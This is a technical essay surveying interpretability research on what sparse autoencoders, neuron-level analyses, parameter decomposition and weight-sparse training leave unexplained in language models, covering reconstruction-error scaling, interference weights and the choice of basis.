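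The hundredfold estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for everything it has learned about. But a model could represent a coffee shop by combining more common features, such as "café", the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name, much as Pythia combines the tokens of an athlete's name to represent the athlete. A dictionary could then contain every feature the model uses and still have no latent for the shop. Nobody knows how often models combine features this way, so the number of missing features could be far smaller than Olah's estimate.

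If the estimate is right, a large enough dictionary would capture the missing features as labelled latents, but a billion latents for particular shops, streets and people would still be a list of separate items.

### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Researchers can't count the features they haven't found, but they can measure how much of the activations a dictionary fails to rebuild. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They found that the error falls as a power of the number of latents, N, but towards a constant rather than towards zero:

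error = c + a × N^(−b)

The largest published test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), from 2024, used a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the true activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power, according to O'Neill and colleagues. Even a very large dictionary could therefore leave out much of what a model needed.

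Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant comes from a part of the activations that has no sparse structure and resembles random noise. They also trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the scaling exponents for the error as about 0.04 for noise and 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. Leaving aside any constant, doubling the number of latents cuts the error by about 3% for noise and 16% for GPT-2. If activations did contain some noise, adding latents would barely reduce the error from it.

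The same survey records a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of the model Gemma 2 9B:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

This gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.22 for a million and 0.19 for a billion. The last figure is extrapolated far beyond the dictionary sizes measured for this model. According to the survey, a fitted constant describes how one method scales and doesn't prove that every method must leave this much error, and the theory of superposition doesn't predict the constant. The known limits on interference apply to reading features out with a linear function, whereas an SAE is nonlinear and is trained to reconstruct the whole activation.

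Rare features probably can't account for most of this error. Suppose Olah is right and the model has 1.3 billion features beyond the dictionary, each active on one token in a billion. A token would then activate 1.3 of them on average. The dictionaries used for the curve have about 60 active latents per token, so if all active features were about equally strong, the missing ones would account for roughly 2% of the activation. The numbers for the missing features are invented, but the example shows that a dictionary could miss nearly all the features, which is "dark matter" in Olah's sense, and still rebuild most of the activation, leaving little dark matter in the sense of reconstruction error.

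### Splitting the error in two

To find out what the error consists of, Engels and colleagues tested how much of it they could predict from the activation. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, most of them from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, skipping the first 200 tokens of each because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

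They began with the size of the error, fitting a linear probe a to the activation x so that

a · x ≈ ‖x − SAE(x)‖²

The probe explained 70–95% of the variation in this squared error. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

Sparse features make it possible for a linear probe to predict an activation's squared length, even though squared length is not a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation can contain two perpendicular features, which always have strengths 2 and 3 when active. Its squared length is 4 if only the first is active, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. A probe that adds 2 times the first feature's strength and 3 times the second's gives the same values. We would therefore expect the size of the error to be predictable if much of the error consisted of sparse features that the dictionary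 hadn't learned.

Next, they predicted the error vector itself. They fitted a matrix B by least squares, with a constant offset omitted here, and used it to split the error:

LinearError(x) = Bx

NonlinearError(x) = x − SAE(x) − Bx

The linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and less for larger dictionaries. These percentages are averages over the dimensions of the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that they aren't necessarily shares of the total error, because some dimensions vary more than others. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but the linear part did more than correct their length, because it pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation (a cosine similarity of about 0.5).

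The nonlinear FVU is the share of variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear part of the error to the SAE's reconstruction. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, when they used the same number of latents per token, while the linear part of the error shrank. In other layers the nonlinear FVU seemed to fall somewhat, but there were few dictionaries to compare.

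Engels and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that the error has three sources:

- **Missing features**, which a larger dictionary could learn.
- **A dense component** of the activation, which no small set of directions captures.
- **Introduced error**, which arises when the SAE gets the direction or strength of its own latents slightly wrong.

If unlearned sparse features and the dense component mostly occupy directions that the dictionary doesn't use, a matrix can extract them from the activation, so they fall in the linear part of the error. Introduced error depends on the nonlinear encoder, so it mostly falls in the nonlinear part. In the fitted curves, the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even for huge dictionaries, and on this account it is the dense component.

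To test the method, they made artificial activations from an SAE's own reconstructions, hid some of the latents, and added known amounts of noise. The estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed when they built activations from random directions. Even without noise, the variance explained changed as they hid more features, when it should have stayed constant. The method therefore depends on real features being arranged much like an SAE's latents, which is hard to check.

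### What the nonlinear error contains

If the nonlinear error consists mainly of mistakes that the SAE introduces, it should contain few features left to learn. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. They chose this dictionary because the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error. A language model's descriptions of the new latents were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. Across 329 dictionaries, the size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation.

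All three results support the same conclusion, but the differences in the training test are small. With an FVU of 0.59, a sparse dictionary can still reconstruct 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so this error may also contain some unlearned features.

A poor encoder could introduce error. An SAE's encoder chooses latents in a single step, and a slower search might choose better ones from the same dictionary. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and adjusts their strengths. This reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged, so the encoder's choice of latents seems to explain little of the nonlinear error.

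The outputs of SAEs on the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream predicted slightly more, between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers caution that this may be misleading, since the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

These experiments do not show that the error consists of memorized facts. Engels and colleagues used ordinary text and did not examine what any part of the error represents. An SAE may have a good latent for an arbitrary fact but lack one for a feature that follows a simple rule, because that feature is rare. One could test for memorized facts directly by taking the error at the last token of athletes' names and checking whether a probe can predict the sport from it, and whether adding the error back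 restores correct answers that were lost when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on a token by a constant often predicted a larger dictionary's squared error on that token. This pattern fits a shared limitation of the method better than it fits scattered missing facts, some of which larger dictionaries should capture.

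### Features that curve

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but some features seem to need several dimensions. In some language models, the days of the week lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers call a shape like this a feature manifold. Olah allows for such features in Anthropic's updates. In his account, moving around the shape changes the meaning, and moving away from zero makes the feature stronger.

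Two latents in each dimension, one for each sign, are enough to represent any point on a circle. But an SAE can sometimes lower its training penalty slightly by giving each small stretch of the circle its own latent, since fewer latents then have to be active at once. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether this "tiling" could use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features.

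In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If every feature has a single fixed direction and strength, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features. The total error then falls as N^(−α), so the model reproduces both the power law and the link between a concept's frequency and whether the dictionary includes it.

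Now suppose that every feature can absorb any number of latents, and that with n latents its error is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, common features keep offering worthwhile improvements, and the number of features that the dictionary finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features because the rest of the latents went to that one feature.

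Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs tile a few shapes very finely, and some of their evidence suggests they don't. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, the SAEs used thousands of latents on some shapes. But when they let the strength of the feature vary, as it seems to in real networks, the error levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Such tiling should also make many latents point in nearly the same direction, but few did in Gemma Scope. They examined a handful of very close pairs in one dictionary, and every pair included a latent that never fired.

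*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) with five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The reconstruction of known curved features kept improving as the number of latents rose well past the number of dimensions those features occupied. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for a particular final digit and others for a particular decade. So real dictionaries use extra latents on curved features, but these experiments don't show that they use so many that too few are left for rare features.

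Curved features would change how to interpret the residue. Someone who found a thousand latents for different parts of one shape might treat them as separate items, when a short description of the shape could replace them all. The survey adds that a curved feature doesn't by itself cause a permanent error, because using more latents, each covering a smaller part of the shape, can keep reducing it.

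### Training data that is too broad

Some of the error may come from spreading a fixed number of latents over too many subjects. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size trained on general text.

The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and recovered more of the model's loss. Their latents were more specific to medicine. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to taste sensations, whereas Gemma Scope latents active on similar text included some for "often", "overall" and forms of "get". The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict with a linear function, as we would expect if the extra latents represented features that the general dictionaries lacked.

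This is good evidence that part of the linear error consists of learnable features. But the comparison favours the medical SAEs for reasons that have little to do with medicine. The researchers put all their examples into a uniform format so that the SAEs wouldn't need many latents for the structure of the text, and a general dictionary hadn't been trained on that format. They also suggest that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for one domain. That conclusion seems premature, since a nonlinear error remained and nobody has a complete list of medical features to check against.

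Training a dictionary on one domain at a time may be a practical way to find rare features. If San Francisco coffee shops are too rare in general text, a researcher could train a dictionary on reviews of them. But covering everything a model knows would take a great many dictionaries, and someone would have to think of each domain first.

### Massive activations that hide the error

Reported errors can also be far too low. In many models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of what the text is about. Massive activations can also make most of the variance lie along a single direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations* reports that this direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

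*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how this affects the score. Let w be the share of the variance along that direction, and call everything else the content. Then

total FVU = w × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − w) × (content FVU)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the content FVU is about 1/(1 − w) times the total FVU. In GPT-2, w is 0.97, which gives a factor of about 33, so an SAE that misses 14% of the content has a total FVU of only about 0.4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890, so its SAEs look almost perfect even though they miss a third of the content.

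The dominant direction also distorts judgments about which latents matter. Many different sets of latents can add up to the same direction, so SAEs with different random starting points use different sets. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second SAE, compared with 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Most of the latents that would look like the most important parts of an explanation therefore depend on the SAE's random starting point.

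The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from about 33% of the content variance to about 22%, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Most of the content error therefore has some other cause. These SAEs were fairly small, with four latents per activation dimension, so larger ones might do better.

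The problem doesn't undermine the results of Engels and colleagues. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the collections they used, the content error was only 1.02–1.05 times the total error. The typical ratio was 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2. In Qwen Scope the ratio was about 99, but leaving out the 0.8% of activations with extreme values lowered it to about 1.03.

### Whether the error affects behaviour

A large error would matter less if the network made no use of the missing part. Marks and colleagues tested this with circuits made of SAE latents. At each layer they added an error node, which holds the difference between the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

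*Circuit Tracing*, which used a dictionary of 10 million latents, also relied on error nodes, which supply whatever the latents miss. Its diagrams reproduce the model's answer exactly on a given prompt only because they include these nodes. According to the survey, 39% of the influence from the prompt to the answer, weighted by strength, ran through at least one error node, compared with 63% when each layer had its own dictionary. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that such diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

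In the reverse test, Engels and colleagues put the SAE's reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B, added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of its error, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance about in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more. So the nonlinear error matters to the model's predictions even if it contains few unlearned features.

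These results could mean that the error contains information later layers need, such as a feature the dictionary lacks. They could also mean that the reconstruction is an unusual input that later layers handle badly, in which case adding back any part of the true activation would help by making the input look more normal. Removing and restoring the error for a whole layer can't easily distinguish these explanations. A more informative test would be to transfer the error from one prompt to another and see whether the answer changes in a specific way.

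Whether SAE errors seem "pathological" depends on what they are compared with. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction increased the model's loss more than a random change of the same size did. This suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important. According to Engels and colleagues, the effect disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random change with one along the difference between two real activations. The network may largely ignore a random direction. The later results suggest that SAE errors are about as harmful as other changes of the same size in directions that real activations take, though they give no reason to think the errors are harmless.

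Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses. The survey describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vectors for various concepts into two components. One, built from directions that affect which words the model goes on to produce, held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The small component was likely to have some advantage because it was built from directions that influence the output, but the example shows that an SAE could reconstruct over 90% of a vector's variance and miss most of what determines the answer.

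SAEs can also use many latents to represent variation that has little effect on a model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction of highest variance at one place in a model had no effect on its behaviour after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### Labelled latents in untrained networks

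An SAE can have low error and readable latents without having found what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models whose random weights held no learned facts or rules.

To score a latent, the researchers had a language model describe it from texts that activated it. They then tested whether a language model could use the description to tell whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the latent. In the larger models, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe,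 and scores fell close to chance.

Heap and colleagues found that latents from the trained models and the random copies differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random copies, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday" and a language model can label it correctly.

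So the labels may be accurate but describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. A dictionary full of latents for single tokens, for example, is close to a list of the vocabulary. The labelled part, as well as the reconstruction error, can therefore be misleading about how much of a model has a short explanation.

Part of the problem is how SAEs are scored. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on transformers trained to predict chess moves, where researchers know the position of every piece. SAE latents from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialized model. A test for specific knowledge can detect what training added. A linear probe scored higher, at 0.98, so the SAEs missed some information that was present in the model.

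A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. According to the survey, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. Two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the directions. Another kind found nearly all of them, so the failure depends on the method. When some features were much more common than others, the first two kinds found 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common.

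## Unreadable connections between features, and the search for better units

Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would show only what features a network represents, not how it computes one feature from others. That computation depends on the weights between features, which can be misleading even when the features they connect are easy to interpret.

Olah and colleagues attribute this to what they call weight superposition. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the connections between features have to share space too. An invented stream with two dimensions is enough to show the effect. The feature "French text" writes (1, 0) to the stream, and "Arabic text" writes (0, 1). The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the stream with the token's own vector, which is (1, 0) for "les" and (0.8, 0.6) for an Arabic letter. The virtual weights are:

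| | "les" | Arabic letter |
|---|---|---|
| "French text" | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Arabic text" | 0 | 0.6 |

The model makes the right prediction in both languages, since "les" scores highest in French text and the Arabic letter scores highest in Arabic text. But someone who reads the right-hand column would conclude that French text is a better sign of an Arabic letter than Arabic text is. The 0.8 is an interference weight, which exists only because the two tokens' vectors overlap.

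### Interference in a toy model

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses its inputs with a matrix W and reconstructs them with its transpose. The product, U = WᵀW, is a table of virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature. Because the network only has to return its input, the ideal table has a 1 where a feature connects to itself and a 0 everywhere else. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, no choice of W can produce that table, and many of the 9,900 entries that should be 0 are not.

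Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from a different random start. The useful weights were positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the Arabic-script features of their two language models.

In this toy model, the useful weights are the large ones, so a size cut-off would remove most of the interference. This is harder in real models. For example, the virtual weights of the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found overlap in size with what looks like interference. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second kind of network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to approximate a more complicated calculation than copying. Its useful and useless weights covered much of the same range of sizes.

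Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the network had unlimited space. The second counts a weight as interference if deleting it doesn't make the loss worse. Suppose the ideal weight is 1, the actual weight is 0.7, and deleting it would make the loss worse. The first definition counts the missing 0.3 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real. Both take a lot of computation to apply, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs.

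An explanation that leaves out interference weights is incomplete, because they are real connections. According to one hypothesis, they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but say that this "warrants serious scrutiny".

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

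In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they trained on about 98 million tokens of ordinary English and code. They approximated its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then multiplied out the matrices to get a virtual weight for every connection among tokens, positions, features and output scores.

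This gave Turner and colleagues about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the size of the original model. The direct path from inputs to output scores shows why there are so many. In the original model, this path runs through 256 dimensions that all tokens share. Written out in full, it needs a weight from each of 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) to each of 4,096 possible next tokens, or about 21 million weights. The expanded model reproduces the original's outputs exactly, but only because they add the transcoder's error back in. They don't score that error, so their results leave out this second kind of residue.

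Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths ranks "E" first. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly. Within the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

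To find out which connections matter, Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether that effect is good or bad. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's score, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability that the model gives the token. A large weight can be ineffective if other paths keep p close to zero. With s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.00008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 1,300 times as much.

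Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone deletes the weight. On a single token, the rise for the same kind of weight is

log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token is the correct one

log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) if it isn't

For a positive weight and an active source, the logarithm is always negative. The weight from "IN" to "utions" never gets the compensating sw, because "utions" is never correct, so deleting the weight can only improve predictions on the training data. The weight does little harm, though, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted those weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped down the list and plausible upper-case continuations rose to the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

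The size of a weight is sometimes informative. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text lead to pieces of Chinese characters and are quite helpful. But the largest weights of a feature for the ends of French words lead to Arabic-script tokens, much as in the invented example. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

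Another feature fires strongly only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of program code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but a second path almost exactly cancels them. Its strongest negative weights, which come from spaces and other whitespace tokens, matter most. Attention sends a similar signal for all whitespace in code, and these weights block it for everything except line breaks. A researcher who looked only for large positive weights would get the mechanism wrong.

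### How many connections remain

Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share kept | Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Guessing evenly among all 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The trained model's loss is 3.38, so training reduced the loss by 4.94 nats per token. Deleting 70% of the virtual weights reverses about 0.2% of that reduction, and deleting 85% reverses 1.4%. The predictions are much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights are left, which is roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters.

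A better way of choosing which weights to delete might help, so Turner and colleagues estimated how many weights are useful at all. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Noise alone could produce that figure, since about half the weights would measure as positive even if all of them were useless. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent of the sample still qualified. At that rate, a single-layer model has tens of millions of connections to explain.

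The benefit is spread very unevenly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, but deleting millions together could have a different effect. Nobody has built the 2.43% model, since finding its weights would require a compute-intensive calculation for each of the 331 million.

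Turner and colleagues attribute the large number of helpful weights to the choice of units (the basis) rather than to the network. The same calculation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. If 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin new ones, linking every ending to every beginning takes 2 million weights. Adding a unit that means "a new word comes next" reduces this to 1,000 weights into the unit and 2,000 out of it. They also note that several of their transcoder features were polysemantic and that the four attention heads probably were too.

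The virtual weights must be partly redundant, because Turner and colleagues computed all 331 million of them from fewer than 5 million trained weights. But they haven't found a basis that makes the model sparse, and some of the helpful weights may store pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". A better basis could replace the 2 million weights in the invented example, but it couldn't replace weights that store arbitrary pairs. The experiment doesn't measure how many of the helpful weights are of each kind.

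### Neurons as the units

If the problem is the choice of basis, the best units might be the network's own neurons, which most of the field had abandoned for learned dictionaries. Early in 2026, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons could be as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

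Cammarata made the case for neurons more broadly that October. In the audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

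According to Cammarata, neurons that seem to do a mixture of unrelated jobs often got that way by coming to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no single property covers both "iy" and "do it yourself". The neuron is still readable, but describing it takes a short list of what it detects and an account of how that list grew.

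Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which found that the principal components of activations in AlexNet, another early image classifier, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than its neurons did.

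*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate may be compatible with the 90% figure, since knowing each neuron's main function is much less than knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons interact.

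Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more measurements in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them on each token. They measured two kinds of leftover:

- **Weak activations.** On each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%.
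- **Imprecise descriptions.** AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A judge model used these to tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

The first number suggests that most activations are unimportant on any given token. The second leaves 27% of the repairable damage unexplained, and it concerns individual neurons, so we can't infer from it how the errors would add up if descriptions replaced a whole layer.

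inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The rise was smaller in other families, from 1.4-fold to about sixfold. Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert that is always active untouched. Counting it, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, though a ranking of all neurons together reduces this to 12%.

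So a larger model can have a smaller percentage of residue and still take longer to explain. If each of the 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, the descriptions for one token would total almost 3 million words. Many of them would also apply to other tokens, so the total for the model wouldn't grow at that rate. But a person who wanted to understand one prediction would still need a way to summarize the descriptions.

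Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they translated that vector into the words it promotes, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but can still be read from them.

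This is more encouraging than the Google DeepMind team's results on Pythia, where neurons for the same athlete had no clear shared role. But it may not shorten the explanation of a fact, since a fact spread over many readable neurons needs a sentence about each one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are precise enough to be useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search generally did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

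How clean neurons look may also depend on the prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unexpected situations (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might not predict it in those situations.

Interference weights would remain even if every neuron were perfectly clean. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, partly because compression everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, the neurons are readable, but they still connect to the next layer's neurons through the compressed residual stream. Multiplying out the matrices between two clean neurons can therefore still give a large weight that does nothing,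 as with the tokens "IN" and "utions", which are also perfectly readable.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It tries to split a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original, with each piece as simple as possible and as few as possible needed on any one input. Apollo Research introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which aims to minimize description length. On toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, it mostly recovered the right pieces, but it needed a lot of tuning and sometimes mixed mechanisms together.

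*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the approach needs. It splits each weight matrix into many simple subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one. A subcomponent is unnecessary on a given input if removing some or all of it doesn't change the output. The method tests this by removing random amounts of many subcomponents at once.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended this in May 2026 to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its main change is to choose the removals adversarially, looking for the combination that does the most damage. Suppose a researcher believes 100 subcomponents are unnecessary, but half of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other half each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, because their effects cancel. Removing a random half typically changes the output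 by about 0.5, but removing only the 50 that add to the output lowers it by 5, which shows that the subcomponents do affect it.

The researchers found that this stricter test changed which parts of a circuit looked important. In their Alignment Forum post about the paper, they write that it casts some doubt on the faithfulness of subnetworks that other methods have found.

Parameter decomposition also handles its leftovers unusually well. For each weight matrix W, the researchers define

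Δ = W − (the sum of all its subcomponents)

and include Δ as an extra component, so nothing in the weights goes missing. Training pushes Δ to be small. The method also treats Δ as unnecessary on every input, which means that the model should give the same output with or without it. A sparse autoencoder's error carries no such requirement, and removing it can badly disrupt a circuit. If the method works, the residue in the weights does have no function, at least on the data that the researchers tested.

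There is some evidence that the explanation also gets shorter. Linsefors, who also worked on the decomposition, reports that it found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than those layers have neurons, whereas SAE dictionaries are usually much larger. The method requires that any combination of unnecessary pieces be removable, so it shouldn't split one mechanism into many near-copies. The researchers found less splitting than with transcoders.

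Counting a network's subcomponents doesn't reveal whether it has learned rules or memorized a list. A network that had stored a thousand unrelated names might need a thousand subcomponents like the ones for "Bryant" and "Woods" in GPT-2. Each would be simple, needed only when its name appears, and impossible to shorten.

In a LessWrong discussion of the method, one participant conceded that it would also have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. The method assumes that the weights are a sum of parts, which Olah and colleagues doubt. They imagine a network that must double two features, which share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if the weight were a sum with a separate 2 for each feature, it would be 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism here, but features that only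 partly share a weight are harder to describe.

Turner and colleagues add that decomposing the weights doesn't remove interference between layers. A piece in one layer still affects a piece in the next through the residual stream, so multiplying the two pieces produces the same sort of misleading connections.

### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they deleted as much of the network as they could while it still performed the task, and studied what remained.

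The circuits left after pruning often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. The OpenAI team says in a post about the work that the circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. They are the shortest explanations that any of these programmes produce, and the residue is everything the pruning deleted. Gao and colleagues test whether a circuit is sufficient by running it alone, and whether it is necessary by removing it from the full model.

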